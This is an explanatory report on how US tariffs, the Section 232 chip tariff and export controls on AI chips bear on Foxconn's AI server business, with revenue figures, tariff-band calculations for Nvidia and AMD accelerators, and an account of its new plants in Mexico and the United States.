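# Foxconn under US tariffs and export controls on AI servers

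## Foxconn's factories and how tariffs and export controls reach them

Foxconn is the trade name of Hon Hai Precision Industry, a Taiwanese company that Terry Gou founded in 1974. It is now the world's largest contract manufacturer of electronics, which means it builds, and sometimes designs, hardware that other companies sell or use. It is best known for assembling Apple's iPhone, but it is also the largest assembler of AI servers, computers built around the accelerator chips that train and run AI models. It supplies these servers singly or as racks of linked units. Many of them go to data centres in the United States, while much of Foxconn's workforce and factory space is in mainland China. US tariffs affect the servers that Foxconn sends into the United States, and US export controls limit which servers it may build in China or deliver there.

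Much of the server business belongs to Foxconn Industrial Internet (FII), a subsidiary the group listed in Shanghai in 2018. Hon Hai kept a large majority of the shares and includes FII in its consolidated accounts, so the group's totals already include FII's sales.

### AI servers in the group's accounts

Foxconn's revenue was NT$1.26 trillion in November 2026, up 49% from a year earlier, and NT$10.24 trillion for the first eleven months, up 41%, according to *雲端引擎停不下！鴻海11月營收1兆2,608億 AI拉貨增49%* by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) puts revenue for July to September at NT$3.016 trillion, or roughly US$92 billion. Cloud and networking products, which include AI servers, made up 54% of that quarter's revenue, and smart consumer electronics, which include phones, made up 29%.

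A year earlier, cloud and networking made up 42% of revenue and consumer products 37%, according to Lokmat Times' *Foxconn reports record third-quarter profit as AI demand soars*. Total revenue grew by 46% over the year, so cloud and networking sales must have risen by nearly 90% and consumer sales by about 14%. Cloud and networking therefore contributed around four fifths of the group's revenue growth. The category also includes other cloud and network equipment, so AI servers alone account for less than 54% of revenue.

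Young Liu, Foxconn's chairman, expects the shift to continue. He told CNBC in October 2026 that AI infrastructure would make up 60% to 65% of revenue within three to five years, not counting devices that run AI locally, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026). He put Foxconn's share of the world AI server market at about 40%, and thought it might reach 45% in 2027 and that 50% was attainable within a few years. He also said that customers had booked all of Foxconn's capacity for at least the next year and a half. The headline of Udinmwen's *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (2026) gives the period as "through 2028", but eighteen months from October 2026 ends in spring 2028.

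The 40% share is Foxconn's own figure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hon Hai sales jump 40% on AI server demand*, reports it as the company's claimed share of AI rack assembly, whereas Liu was speaking of AI servers, and neither account makes clear whether it is measured in units or value. The figure has been steady, at "nearly 40%" in Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity*, published when Foxconn was forecasting its first quarter of 2026, and slightly higher in May in the headline of DIGITIMES's *Foxconn tops 40% AI server share, CPO leadership in sight*. Foxconn forecast that its rack shipments would more than double over the same year. If both figures are right, the whole market has been growing at about that pace, and Foxconn would have to grow much faster than the market to reach a 50% share.

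### From chip to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia usually design the accelerators. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip foundry, makes most of these processors in Taiwan. Each processor then goes into a package with stacks of fast memory, which come largely from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. Foxconn's main work begins with the packaged chip.

A factory then solders the packaged chips onto a circuit board with power circuits and connectors. Workers fit the board into a metal tray with storage, network cards and cooling plates to make a server. Many AI servers then go into a rack, a cabinet that also holds switches, power supplies, cabling and coolant pipes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, links 72 accelerators in one rack so closely that software can treat them as a single large processor. The assembler has to run such a rack under load before shipping it, because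 a leaking pipe or faulty link is much harder to fix at the customer's site. The data centre operator then connects the rack to power, water and the network.

Foxconn assembles the racks that house Nvidia's accelerators, has long made server boards, and is trying to take on more of the supply chain. *Foxconn's AI infrastructure edge goes beyond assembly* (Tu, 2026) lists materials processing, the assembly of optical communications parts, AI racks and modular data centres among the abilities that Foxconn showed at its technology day in autumn 2026. At the same event, Liu objected to the company's image as a mere "Box Mover", according to *Foxconn argues it is more than a box mover in AI hardware* (Tu, 2026). The showcase is evidence of what Foxconn can make, but it does not establish how much of a typical rack the company makes itself and how much it buys in. That split affects how many parts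 cross a border under Foxconn's name.

The remaining parts come from a wider set of countries. Across the industry, Taiwanese-owned suppliers make many of the metal cases, cooling parts, power supplies and cables in factories in Taiwan, mainland China and South-East Asia. The mix in any one Foxconn rack may differ.

### What Foxconn makes in mainland China

Phones are the best-documented part of Foxconn's business in mainland China. Foxconn still assembles most of its iPhones there, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026), although its Indian plants now produce most of those sold in the United States. The iPhone complex at Zhengzhou, in central China, employed about 200,000 people in late 2022. Liu said in August 2020 that 30% of the group's total capacity was outside China, up from 25% in June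 2019. That figure is more than six years old, covers all of Foxconn's products and predates the AI server boom, so it doesn't reliably show where the servers are made today.

Foxconn is expanding AI server production outside China. According to the Reuters report, factories under construction in Mexico and Texas will make AI servers for Nvidia. *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico* (Tu, 2026) adds that Foxconn was aiming to raise its capital spending by more than 30% in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai's 2026 capex to focus on AI expansion* (2026) reports that the money would go mainly into AI production, with the United States singled out for expansion. None of these reports gives the share of AI servers that Chinese plants still make, and the statement about iPhones cannot be assumed to apply to AI servers.

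A server rack that Foxconn assembles in Texas may well contain cables, metalwork or circuit boards from mainland China, judging by where the industry's suppliers are. If so, moving final assembly out of China leaves part of the server's supply chain there.

### Tariffs and who pays them

A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country. In the United States, the customs service collects it from the importer of record, the person or firm legally responsible for the shipment. Under US law, this can be the owner or purchaser of the goods, or a customs broker appointed by either. A foreign factory owes nothing unless it or an affiliate is the importer of record.

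The chip tariff is the most important tariff for AI servers. Proclamation 11002 of 14 January 2026 imposed it under Section 232, the part of a 1962 trade law that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security. The tariff is 25% on certain advanced chips and on products containing them, but it exempts those meant for use in US data centres.

Rules of origin determine which country a product counts as coming from, and so which duty applies. US customs generally assigns origin to the last country where the product was substantially transformed, meaning that it became an article with a new name, character or use. Simple assembly may not be enough. Some tariffs also allow drawback, a refund of import duty when the goods leave the country again.

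It is harder to tell who ends up paying a tariff when the exporter is a contract manufacturer, because the company that assembles a server may never own its most expensive parts. Under consignment, the customer buys the accelerators and supplies them to Foxconn, which charges for the other parts and its work. Under the other arrangement, Foxconn buys the accelerators and resells them inside the finished server. If a server is worth $100, made up of $80 for the accelerators, $14 for other parts and labour, and $6 of gross profit for Foxconn, a 25% duty on the whole server would be $25.

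| | Customer owns the chips | Foxconn buys and resells the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's invoice | $20 | $100 |
| Foxconn's gross margin | 30% | 6% |
| Value for customs | $100 | $100 |
| Duty at 25% | $25 | $25 |

The duty is the same in both columns. When a buyer supplies components to a foreign manufacturer free of charge, US customs law adds their value to the price of the imported product. Consignment may change who owes the duty, however. A customer that owns the chips and takes delivery abroad will usually import the server and owe the duty. If Foxconn has bought the chips and promised delivery in the United States with duty paid, Foxconn or its US affiliate owes the $25 and must pay it before the customer pays the invoice.

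Foxconn could not absorb a 25% duty on the full value of a server for long. Its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 6.02% and its operating margin 3.83%, according to 黃 (2026) in *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Hon Hai's *FY 2026Q3 has been approved by the BOD* lists a gross margin of 6.10% for the first nine months. The duty would be about four times the gross profit Foxconn makes on an average sale of the same value, though these margins are averages over phones, computers and servers, and the four product categories in the results do not separate consigned chips from purchased ones.

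Foxconn would therefore have to pass most of the cost on, through the contract or a later price change. Conditions in late 2026 probably favour it, because its capacity is booked well ahead and Liu told investors in November that he expected demand to keep exceeding supply in 2027. But its customers include some of the world's largest companies, which can take orders to rival assemblers if the price rises too far.

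Assembling servers in Texas can spare Foxconn the duty on the finished racks, because they no longer cross the border. But whoever imports the accelerators and boards inside them, which are the most valuable parts, still owes any duty that applies.

### Export controls

Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence first. Unlike a tariff, a licence requirement cannot be met simply by paying. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips.

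The export controls also apply outside the United States. They cover American goods anywhere in the world and, under the foreign direct product rule, some goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. An Nvidia accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan can fall under the rule even if it never enters the United States. The chip remains controlled after it is mounted on a board and installed in a server, because the controls list computers that contain such chips as well as the chips themselves.

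Whether a chip falls under the strictest controls depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP hardly changes. Multiplying by bit length lets regulators compare chips that work at different levels of precision.

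The export controls affect Foxconn's production of AI servers in China as well as the sale of finished servers to customers there. Sending a controlled accelerator to a mainland factory counts as an export to China, even if the finished server will later leave the country, so it needs a licence or an exception. Phones do not contain chips of this class, which is one reason Foxconn can keep assembling iPhones in Zhengzhou under rules that make it difficult to build the most advanced AI servers there.

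Ownership of the chips can decide who owes a duty, but not owning them gives an assembler much less protection under export controls. The US rules prohibit a company from transporting, storing, servicing or transferring a controlled item when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. An assembler can therefore break that rule while working on a customer's consigned chips, even if it never buys or sells any.

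## The US chip tariff and the servers Foxconn builds

### Servers under the general tariffs

Servers have largely escaped the broad tariffs that the United States has imposed since April 2025. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The first exemptions covered semiconductors but not the computers built from them. Five days later, Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst who expected most investment in AI data centres to freeze for a time because the tariffs applied to nearly every component. On 11 April, the White House added computers, servers and their parts to the exemptions and backdated the change to 5 April.

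*The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an essay written later that year, estimates that importers of computers and parts had by then avoided $8.9 billion in duty at the 10% baseline rate, or $19.2 billion at country-specific rates. Both figures assume that the duty would not have changed how much they bought. AI-related imports reached $265 billion in 2025, according to an economist's accounting in Fortune (2026).

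The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation on 1 April 2025 into chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. Servers contain chips, so the investigation could lead to a separate duty on them, but it imposed none itself.

On 15 January 2026, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement that lowered the reciprocal rate on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Servers were already exempt, so the cut did not affect them. The agreement also lets a Taiwanese company that builds chip plants in the United States import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the plant is finished. This allowance would mainly benefit chipmakers such as TSMC rather than server assemblers such as Foxconn.

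In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, and imposed duties under it on 24 July (TechNews, *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限*, 2026). *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports rates of 10% to 12.5%, with Taiwan at 10%, on 60 economies that Washington accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

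Servers are probably exempt from the July duties, but this is less certain. If they are not, the duty on a $100 server from Taiwan is $10. The best evidence is indirect. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published on 23 October by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), treats a Section 301 duty on servers as a future risk. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, campaigns against tariffs on data centre equipment, so it would have had strong reason to count a duty already in force.

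More tariffs may follow. On 25 November the US Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce and proposed duties on their goods (USTR, 2026). Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) gives ceilings of 15% for Taiwan and 20% for most Chinese goods. China's 20% would be added to older duties of roughly 25%, according to Stevenson (2026), in *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*. USTR has not yet made a finding on Mexico, where Foxconn also builds servers. Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, thought the duties might start in January, but comments are open until 5 January 2027 and USTR has set no date for a decision. CCIA has asked for a data centre exemption from these duties too.

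### What the chip tariff covers

Proclamation 11002 took effect on 15 January 2026. The duty depends on a product's customs classification, the chips inside it and its intended use, according to the proclamation's annex in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

The tariff covers three subheadings of the US tariff schedule:

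- **8471.50:** processing units, with or without storage, input or output units in the same housing. Most servers belong here.
- **8471.80:** other units of data processing machines.
- **8473.30:** parts and accessories of those machines, including many circuit boards.

These descriptions follow the tariff schedule. White & Case's legal alert *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes 8471.50 as parts and accessories, but that description belongs to 8473.30. Loose chips normally enter under heading 8542, which is not on the list, so the "chip tariff" applies to boards, modules and complete machines.

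A product in one of these subheadings is subject to the tariff only if it contains a logic chip within one of two bands. In the first, TPP must be above 14,000 and below 17,500, and memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory) above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second. In the second, TPP must be between 20,800 and 21,100, and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. One such chip makes the whole product dutiable. Unless an exemption applies, the importer of a server with H200s therefore owes 25% of the server's full customs value, including the power supplies and the metalwork.

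The annex still exempts products from the duty if they are intended for US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, the public sector, or consumer or civil industrial uses outside data centres. The commerce secretary can add other uses. The data centre exemption applies only to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work, so an H200 server for a small commercial data centre would need a different exemption.

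White & Case notes that the official instructions do not specify how an importer should prove the intended use. Under older end-use provisions, customs requires documents that show where the goods went. When Foxconn is the importer, it would need such documents from its customers, since it does not control what happens to a server after delivery.

The proclamation also rules out drawback refunds, which matters most for H200s passing through the United States on their way to China. Using a foreign trade zone, where companies can hold or process imports before paying duty, does not avoid the tariff either. Covered goods must enter the zone in a status that fixes their classification on arrival, so building them into another product there does not remove the duty.

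### Which servers would pay

According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and the chip's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it falls inside the first band. Nvidia's headline speed is twice as high, but it relies on skipping zeros in the data, and the annex counts only the speed without that shortcut. The annex formula also multiplies by two because it starts from combined multiply-and-add steps, but datasheets already count each step as two operations, so the figure doesn't need doubling again.

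Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack performs about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 40,000, with a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The same calculation for other chips, using the makers' specifications, gives these results:

| Accelerator | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | None |
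| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | First |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Second |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, per processor | 40,000 | 8,000 | None |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, per processor | 60,000 | 8,000 | None |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack, per processor | at least 140,000 | 22,000 | None |

The tariff does not cover the newer racks because their processors are too powerful. This would be true even if customs treated the two pieces of silicon inside each processor as separate chips. Half of a GB200 processor would have a TPP of 20,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000, which still fits neither band, and the halves of the later processors would be further outside. Totals for the whole rack don't count, because the annex tests each chip separately and ignores memory that a chip reaches over a link to other chips.

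The bands therefore exclude these racks from the chip tariff, whatever their use. Press accounts have tended to credit the data centre exemption instead. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes the almost untaxed entry of $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 to the exemption. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, also writes that the exemption spared the AI buildout from the tariff, though heVolume describes the bands as well. The exemption does protect H200 and MI325X servers bound for large US data centres, but Nvidia's sales had largely moved to newer processors by 2026, and those would have entered free of the chip tariff even without the exemption.

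The narrow bands look deliberate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and White & Case concludes that the tariff is aimed at chips that enter the United States for testing before export to China. Ending the data centre exemption would therefore not affect Foxconn's newest racks unless the bands also changed; a new tariff with a wider scope is the larger risk.

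### The second phase

Under the proclamation, a second phase would impose broader semiconductor duties at a "significant" rate, with an offset programme for companies that invest in US chip production. The proclamation also required the commerce secretary to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips in US data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the existing tariff. Stan noted on 27 August that the Commerce Department had not published the report.

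On the same day, POLITICO reported, citing eight unnamed people, that the administration was considering duties on products built with chips, including laptops, games consoles and data centre servers. Four of them said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured giving each company a duty-free chip quota tied to the production it had committed to in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce officials had also indicated privately that the January exemptions might not carry over. The plan could still change, and the officials were discussing a gradual start.

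The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that on 2 September Lutnick publicly promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs and those that do not build there should expect them. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes a broad tariff with an exemption for companies that commit to US manufacturing. The difference between producing and committing to produce matters to a company whose plants are still under construction.

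It is also unclear whether assembling servers would count as US production. If the quota covers only chips, the relief would go to chipmakers and perhaps to designers such as Nvidia, and Foxconn would depend on its customers to pass some of it on. If assembly counts, Foxconn could earn relief through its own American plants. SETN's *劍指台灣？川普傳擬擴大晶片關稅 「這些產品」全中招* names Foxconn among the Taiwanese companies that the plan would push to expand in the United States, but this is the broadcaster's reading of the proposal, not a company statement.

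The second phase had not arrived by late October, when CCIA said the data centre exemption was still under review. The tariffs proposed in November came under Section 301 and did not change Proclamation 11002.

### What a tariff on servers might cost

The most detailed published estimate, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026), assumes that the second phase puts 25% on both chips and servers and drops the data centre exemption. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data centre spending, and CCIA assumes that the United States imports 80% of it. The tariff would then act as a 15.6% tax on construction (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25).

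The next step relies more on judgement. CCIA assumes that large cloud companies, which account for 60% of the buildout, would cancel, delay or move 10% of their spending. It assumes 40% for independent developers, which account for 30% of the buildout and have much more debt, and 20% for the remaining tenth. The affected spending comes to 20% of the $2.25 trillion planned for 2026 to 2030. That is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year, which CCIA converts into 243,000 jobs at risk.

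The October update doubled the result to about $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs. The 15.6% tax is unchanged, and most of the increase comes from a larger investment plan for 2027 to 2031.

CCIA has an interest in the result because its members include Google and Meta (정, 2026, *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*), which both buy servers on a very large scale. CCIA shows its arithmetic but offers little evidence for the shares of spending that each group would withdraw, and the estimate depends heavily on those shares. The estimate also counts projects that companies would only delay beyond 2030. CCIA also argues that shortages are already holding back the buildout. If so, some of the equipment that one developer gave up would go to another, and total construction would fall by less than the estimate implies.

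The estimate also leaves out relief for companies that invest in the United States, which is central to the policy Lutnick described. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers a tariff with such relief. It predicts that the tariff would add little to the cost of data centres, because most of the large chip and cloud companies have committed to invest in the United States. CCIA funded this study too, so a finding that weakens the case for alarm is more persuasive.

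How the tariff treats servers matters more to Foxconn than how it treats loose chips. CSIS estimates that about 80% of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other products, so exempting chips but not servers would lift only about a fifth of the burden. CCIA calculates that exempting servers while keeping a 25% tariff on the rest would reduce the tax on construction from 15.6% to about 4.7%. A duty on servers but not on chips would favour final assembly in the United States, although CSIS expects moving assembly there to take several years.

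The administration defends the tariff as a way to secure the US chip supply. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, which leaves its industry and armed forces exposed if foreign supply fails. A White House spokesman told reporters in August that bringing chipmaking back was a top priority for Trump.

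CCIA's model leaves out the value of a safer supply, so it cannot show whether the tariff would be worth its cost. CCIA's stronger argument is that American plants cannot replace enough imported chips before 2030, however high the duty. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from another Washington think tank, disputes the security argument itself, arguing that more expensive chips would weaken the technology industries on which national security depends. A tariff on assembled servers would serve the stated aim even less directly, because it could bring Foxconn's assembly lines to Texas while the accelerators still came from Taiwan.

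### Foxconn's forecasts and results

Foxconn warned about tariffs before the reciprocal tariffs existed. On its results call of 14 March 2025, Liu said tariffs were giving the chief executives of Foxconn's customers a headache and that the year ahead was hard to predict. In May, with the tariffs in force, Foxconn became more cautious about the full year, citing tariffs and exchange rates. Its 2025 revenue still rose about 18%, to roughly NT$8.1 trillion.

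In July 2025 Foxconn reported record second-quarter revenue and again warned about geopolitics and exchange rates. It still forecast that third-quarter revenue would grow both quarter on quarter and year on year. The forecast was correct, with revenue up about 11% year on year.

By 2026 revenue was growing much faster, and Liu's public warnings were more about tight supply. His AI server forecasts do not separate out the effect of tariffs, so they don't show what the second phase might cost the company.

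Foxconn's caution in 2025 turned out to be excessive because its fastest-growing product was exempt from the reciprocal tariffs and its newest racks fell outside the chip tariff's bands. Foxconn has therefore not yet had to sell AI servers under a 25% duty, so its results are a limited guide to the effects of a future tariff. If the second phase starts while Foxconn is still filling existing orders, some of those orders will face a tariff that was not in force when customers placed them, and the contracts will determine how much of the cost Foxconn bears.

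## Moving AI server assembly to Mexico, the United States and elsewhere

Foxconn was already adding server capacity in Mexico and Texas before the first tariffs of 2025. Much of the expansion is new capacity for products that Foxconn's Chinese factories probably never made in volume, although reports often describe it as a move out of China.

The investment figures are hard to compare because some are purchase prices for land and buildings, some are capital that Foxconn sent to a subsidiary, and others are local estimates for a whole project that may include both.

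### Plants in Mexico

The largest project is in Guadalajara, Mexico. TrendForce's *Trump’s Tariffs Likely to Hit Taiwan’s AI Server Supply Chain* (2024) cites a Reuters report that Foxconn was building the world's largest plant for Nvidia's GB200 superchips, modules that each join a general-purpose processor to two accelerators. Press accounts have put the project's cost at about $900 million.

The amounts Foxconn has disclosed are smaller. It put $241.2 million into its Mexican subsidiary in August 2024 for AI server production in Chihuahua, a state on the Texas border. In February 2025 it acquired a 42-hectare property in Jalisco, and in August it announced another $168 million for FII's plant there, according to Mexico News Daily's *Foxconn invests US $168M to expand AI server production at Jalisco plant* (2025). The plant had already begun making AI servers by then.

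*Taiwán gana terreno en la industria de IA en México* (Tapia, 2026) points out that Mexico's investment statistics record only $40 million of direct investment from Taiwan in 2025, although Foxconn and its rivals Inventec and Quanta were all expanding server production. Foxconn announced an investment four times as large in August. The plants could still be under construction despite the low figure, because a Taiwanese group can finance a Mexican plant through a company in a third country, and announced money may arrive in a later year.

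### Plants in the United States and Taiwan

Foxconn's Houston operation occupies several properties and serves at least two customers. On 26 November 2024, the day after Trump threatened a 25% tariff on Mexican goods, Foxconn approved $33 million for land and buildings in Houston. In 2025 it leased two more Texas plants, totalling 601,600 square feet, for about ten years each, according to TrendForce (2025). That June it bought Fairbanks Logistics Park, a 100-acre site in north-west Houston.

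FreightWaves' *As US imposes tariffs, Foxconn counters with regional realignment* cites a local business group's estimate of $450 million and 600 jobs for the Fairbanks project. The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026) gives a purchase price of $142 million and describes a $71.9 million expansion due to be finished in early 2027. The $450 million probably includes the purchase and may include the expansion, so adding the three figures would overstate the investment.

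Q-Edge, the Foxconn subsidiary at Fairbanks, makes AI servers for Apple's data centres. Apple announced the first shipments in October 2025.

It is less clear when Foxconn started making servers for Nvidia in Houston. In April 2025, Nvidia expected mass production there to begin within 12 to 15 months, by July 2026 at the latest. Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) already described the plant as producing Nvidia servers. But Lee's *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (2026) describes a Dallas plant, opened by Foxconn's rival Wistron on 21 July 2026, as the first US mass-production plant among Nvidia's manufacturing partners. Both accounts could be right if Foxconn's early output was small.

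Foxconn says it already makes AI servers in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The state's development agency verified that Foxconn had invested nearly $717 million there by the end of 2024 (WEDC, 2025). Only $34.5 million of that came in 2024, and the site began as a project to make display screens, so most of the money was not for AI servers. In November 2025, Foxconn committed to investing another $569 million and creating 1,374 jobs.

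Foxconn sold its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, a former car factory, along with the machinery for $375 million in August 2025. Liu said the buyer was the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Wen-Yee Lee reported for Reuters. Foxconn and SoftBank each own half of the venture that manages production, but SoftBank owns all of the site and equipment, according to Liu's remarks in WFMJ's *report foxconn will manufacture data center equipment in lordstown*. SoftBank therefore carries much of the capital cost, and Foxconn earns its share by running the factory.

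In late 2025, Reuters relayed a report that Lordstown would start making modular data centres, which arrive on site already assembled, in early 2026. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* still described the factory as being retooled. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Foxconn Plans Manufacturing Growth at Lordstown Plant* (2026) lists AI components and server racks as the plant's products and 2027 as the year for building up capacity. According to the Tribune Chronicle's *Waterline extension, traffic signal upgrades planned for expansion at Lordstown plant* (2026), SoftBank's property company also plans to enlarge the building in 2027 and will fund a water main extension and traffic signals under an agreement the village has approved.

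Foxconn has also bought 110,100 square feet of buildings in Santa Clara, California. AppleInsider's *iPhone maker Foxconn expands Santa Clara operation for AI hardware* (2026) infers from property filings that the buildings will become factories. In Taiwan, Foxconn builds AI servers through Ingrasys, a subsidiary based in Taoyuan.

| Site | Reported money | AI products | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
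| Guadalajara, Jalisco | About $900 million for the project; $168 million disclosed in August 2025 | Nvidia superchip modules and servers | Producing and expanding |
| Chihuahua | $241.2 million, August 2024 | AI servers | Expanding; AI output undisclosed |
| Houston, Texas | $33 million, November 2024; about $450 million for Fairbanks from 2025 | Servers for Apple and Nvidia | Producing for Apple; start of volume production for Nvidia unclear |
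| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | $569 million more, November 2025 | AI servers | Producing and expanding |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Foxconn sold the site for $375 million, August 2025 | Server racks and other data centre equipment | Retooling; build-up planned for 2027 |
| Santa Clara, California | Price undisclosed, filings of October 2026 | Probably AI hardware | Bought |
| Taoyuan, Taiwan | No separate figure | AI servers | Producing |

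### How much production left China

Mexico already supplied most US server imports before the AI boom showed up in Foxconn's accounts. Its share was 67.4% in 2023, according to figures that TrendForce took from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*. Makers of ordinary servers had probably moved some production out of China by then, since US duties on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 gave them a reason to leave.

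When the GB200 NVL72 AI rack appeared in 2024, the United States had required a licence to export chips that powerful to China since October 2022. Foxconn is therefore unlikely to have had a large production line for its newest AI racks in mainland China that it could move. It may have assembled earlier AI servers there, but its results do not break down AI server production by country.

Foxconn is still investing in its Chinese factories. *Foxconn shifts China manufacturing from expansion to upgrade* (Tu, 2026) reports that the money is going into new equipment, precision manufacturing and higher-end products at existing plants, while large additions to capacity go to the United States, Mexico, India and Vietnam. China's share of Foxconn's total capacity can therefore fall even if no Chinese plant closes.

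Some parts for the Texas servers may also still come from China. In December 2025 Q-Edge asked for permission to manufacture in a foreign trade zone in Houston. The Federal Register notice, *Foreign-Trade Zone (FTZ) 84, Notification of Proposed Production Activity* (2025), lists imported circuit boards for servers, power supplies, heat sinks, cables and metal brackets. It states that some of the materials could owe Section 301 duties, depending on their country of origin. Those duties fell mainly on Chinese goods at the time, so this suggests Q-Edge wanted to be able to use Chinese parts. It is weak evidence that Q-Edge does use them, because the notice names no countries and such lists cover anything a company might import.

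### Why Foxconn built where it did

Foxconn funded its Mexican subsidiary in August 2024, three months before the US election, and by that autumn was building the plant for GB200 modules. The 2025 tariffs therefore could not have been the original cause of the move. American customers needed the new racks, and Foxconn already had factories in Mexico.

Trump's threat of a tariff on Mexico clearly influenced the next step. Within days, cloud companies and server brands were asking Taiwanese manufacturers for production outside Mexico, preferably in the United States, according to industry sources in TrendForce's *Taiwanese Server ODMs Seek Production Capabilities Outside Mexico Amid Trump's Tariff Threat* (2024). The tariff threat therefore acted partly through customers' requests. Foxconn approved the Houston purchase so soon after the threat that it must already have been preparing the purchase,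 although the threat may have settled the decision.

In August 2025, Liu said Foxconn could supply customers from its own US factories if they faced heavy tariff pressure. FreightWaves linked the remark to a new 20% tariff on Taiwanese goods, but servers were exempt from that tariff. For AI servers, a US factory offered protection against the duties that might result from the Section 232 investigation.

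Demand has been at least as important since then. Foxconn attributed its Wisconsin expansion to rising orders from US customers and a wish for stronger domestic supply chains. The state offered tax credits of up to $96 million, or 8% of the roughly $1.2 billion investment. Credits of that size might help Wisconsin compete with another state, but they would not justify a factory that Foxconn did not otherwise want. Foxconn's rivals are also investing in US production. *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026) reports that eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory purchases and plans in Texas since January 2024. One of them, Wiwynn, opened a plant near El Paso in September 2026. *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026) attributes the move to AI demand that is drawing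 cloud companies and their suppliers towards North American production.

The weight of the racks is a weak reason to assemble them near customers. A GB200 NVL72 weighs about 1.4 tonnes and costs around $3 million. Even at $10 per kilogram, flying one across the Pacific would cost about $14,000, or less than 0.5% of its price. A nearby factory does save time, and its engineers can reach a faulty rack sooner. These advantages matter more when a data centre is sitting idle waiting for equipment.

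In July 2026 Liu offered a broader explanation, "sovereign AI", which usually means that a country wants control over the AI systems it relies on. *Foxconn's Young Liu says sovereign AI is turning data center supply chains* (Tu, 2026) reports his argument that this demand has spread from where data is stored to the data centres themselves and then to their suppliers, forcing a structural change in manufacturing. Governments that pay for data centres can insist on local production, but private American companies buy most of the racks that Foxconn sells in the United States. Those companies' fear of tariffs and need for fast delivery explain the Texas plants more directly.

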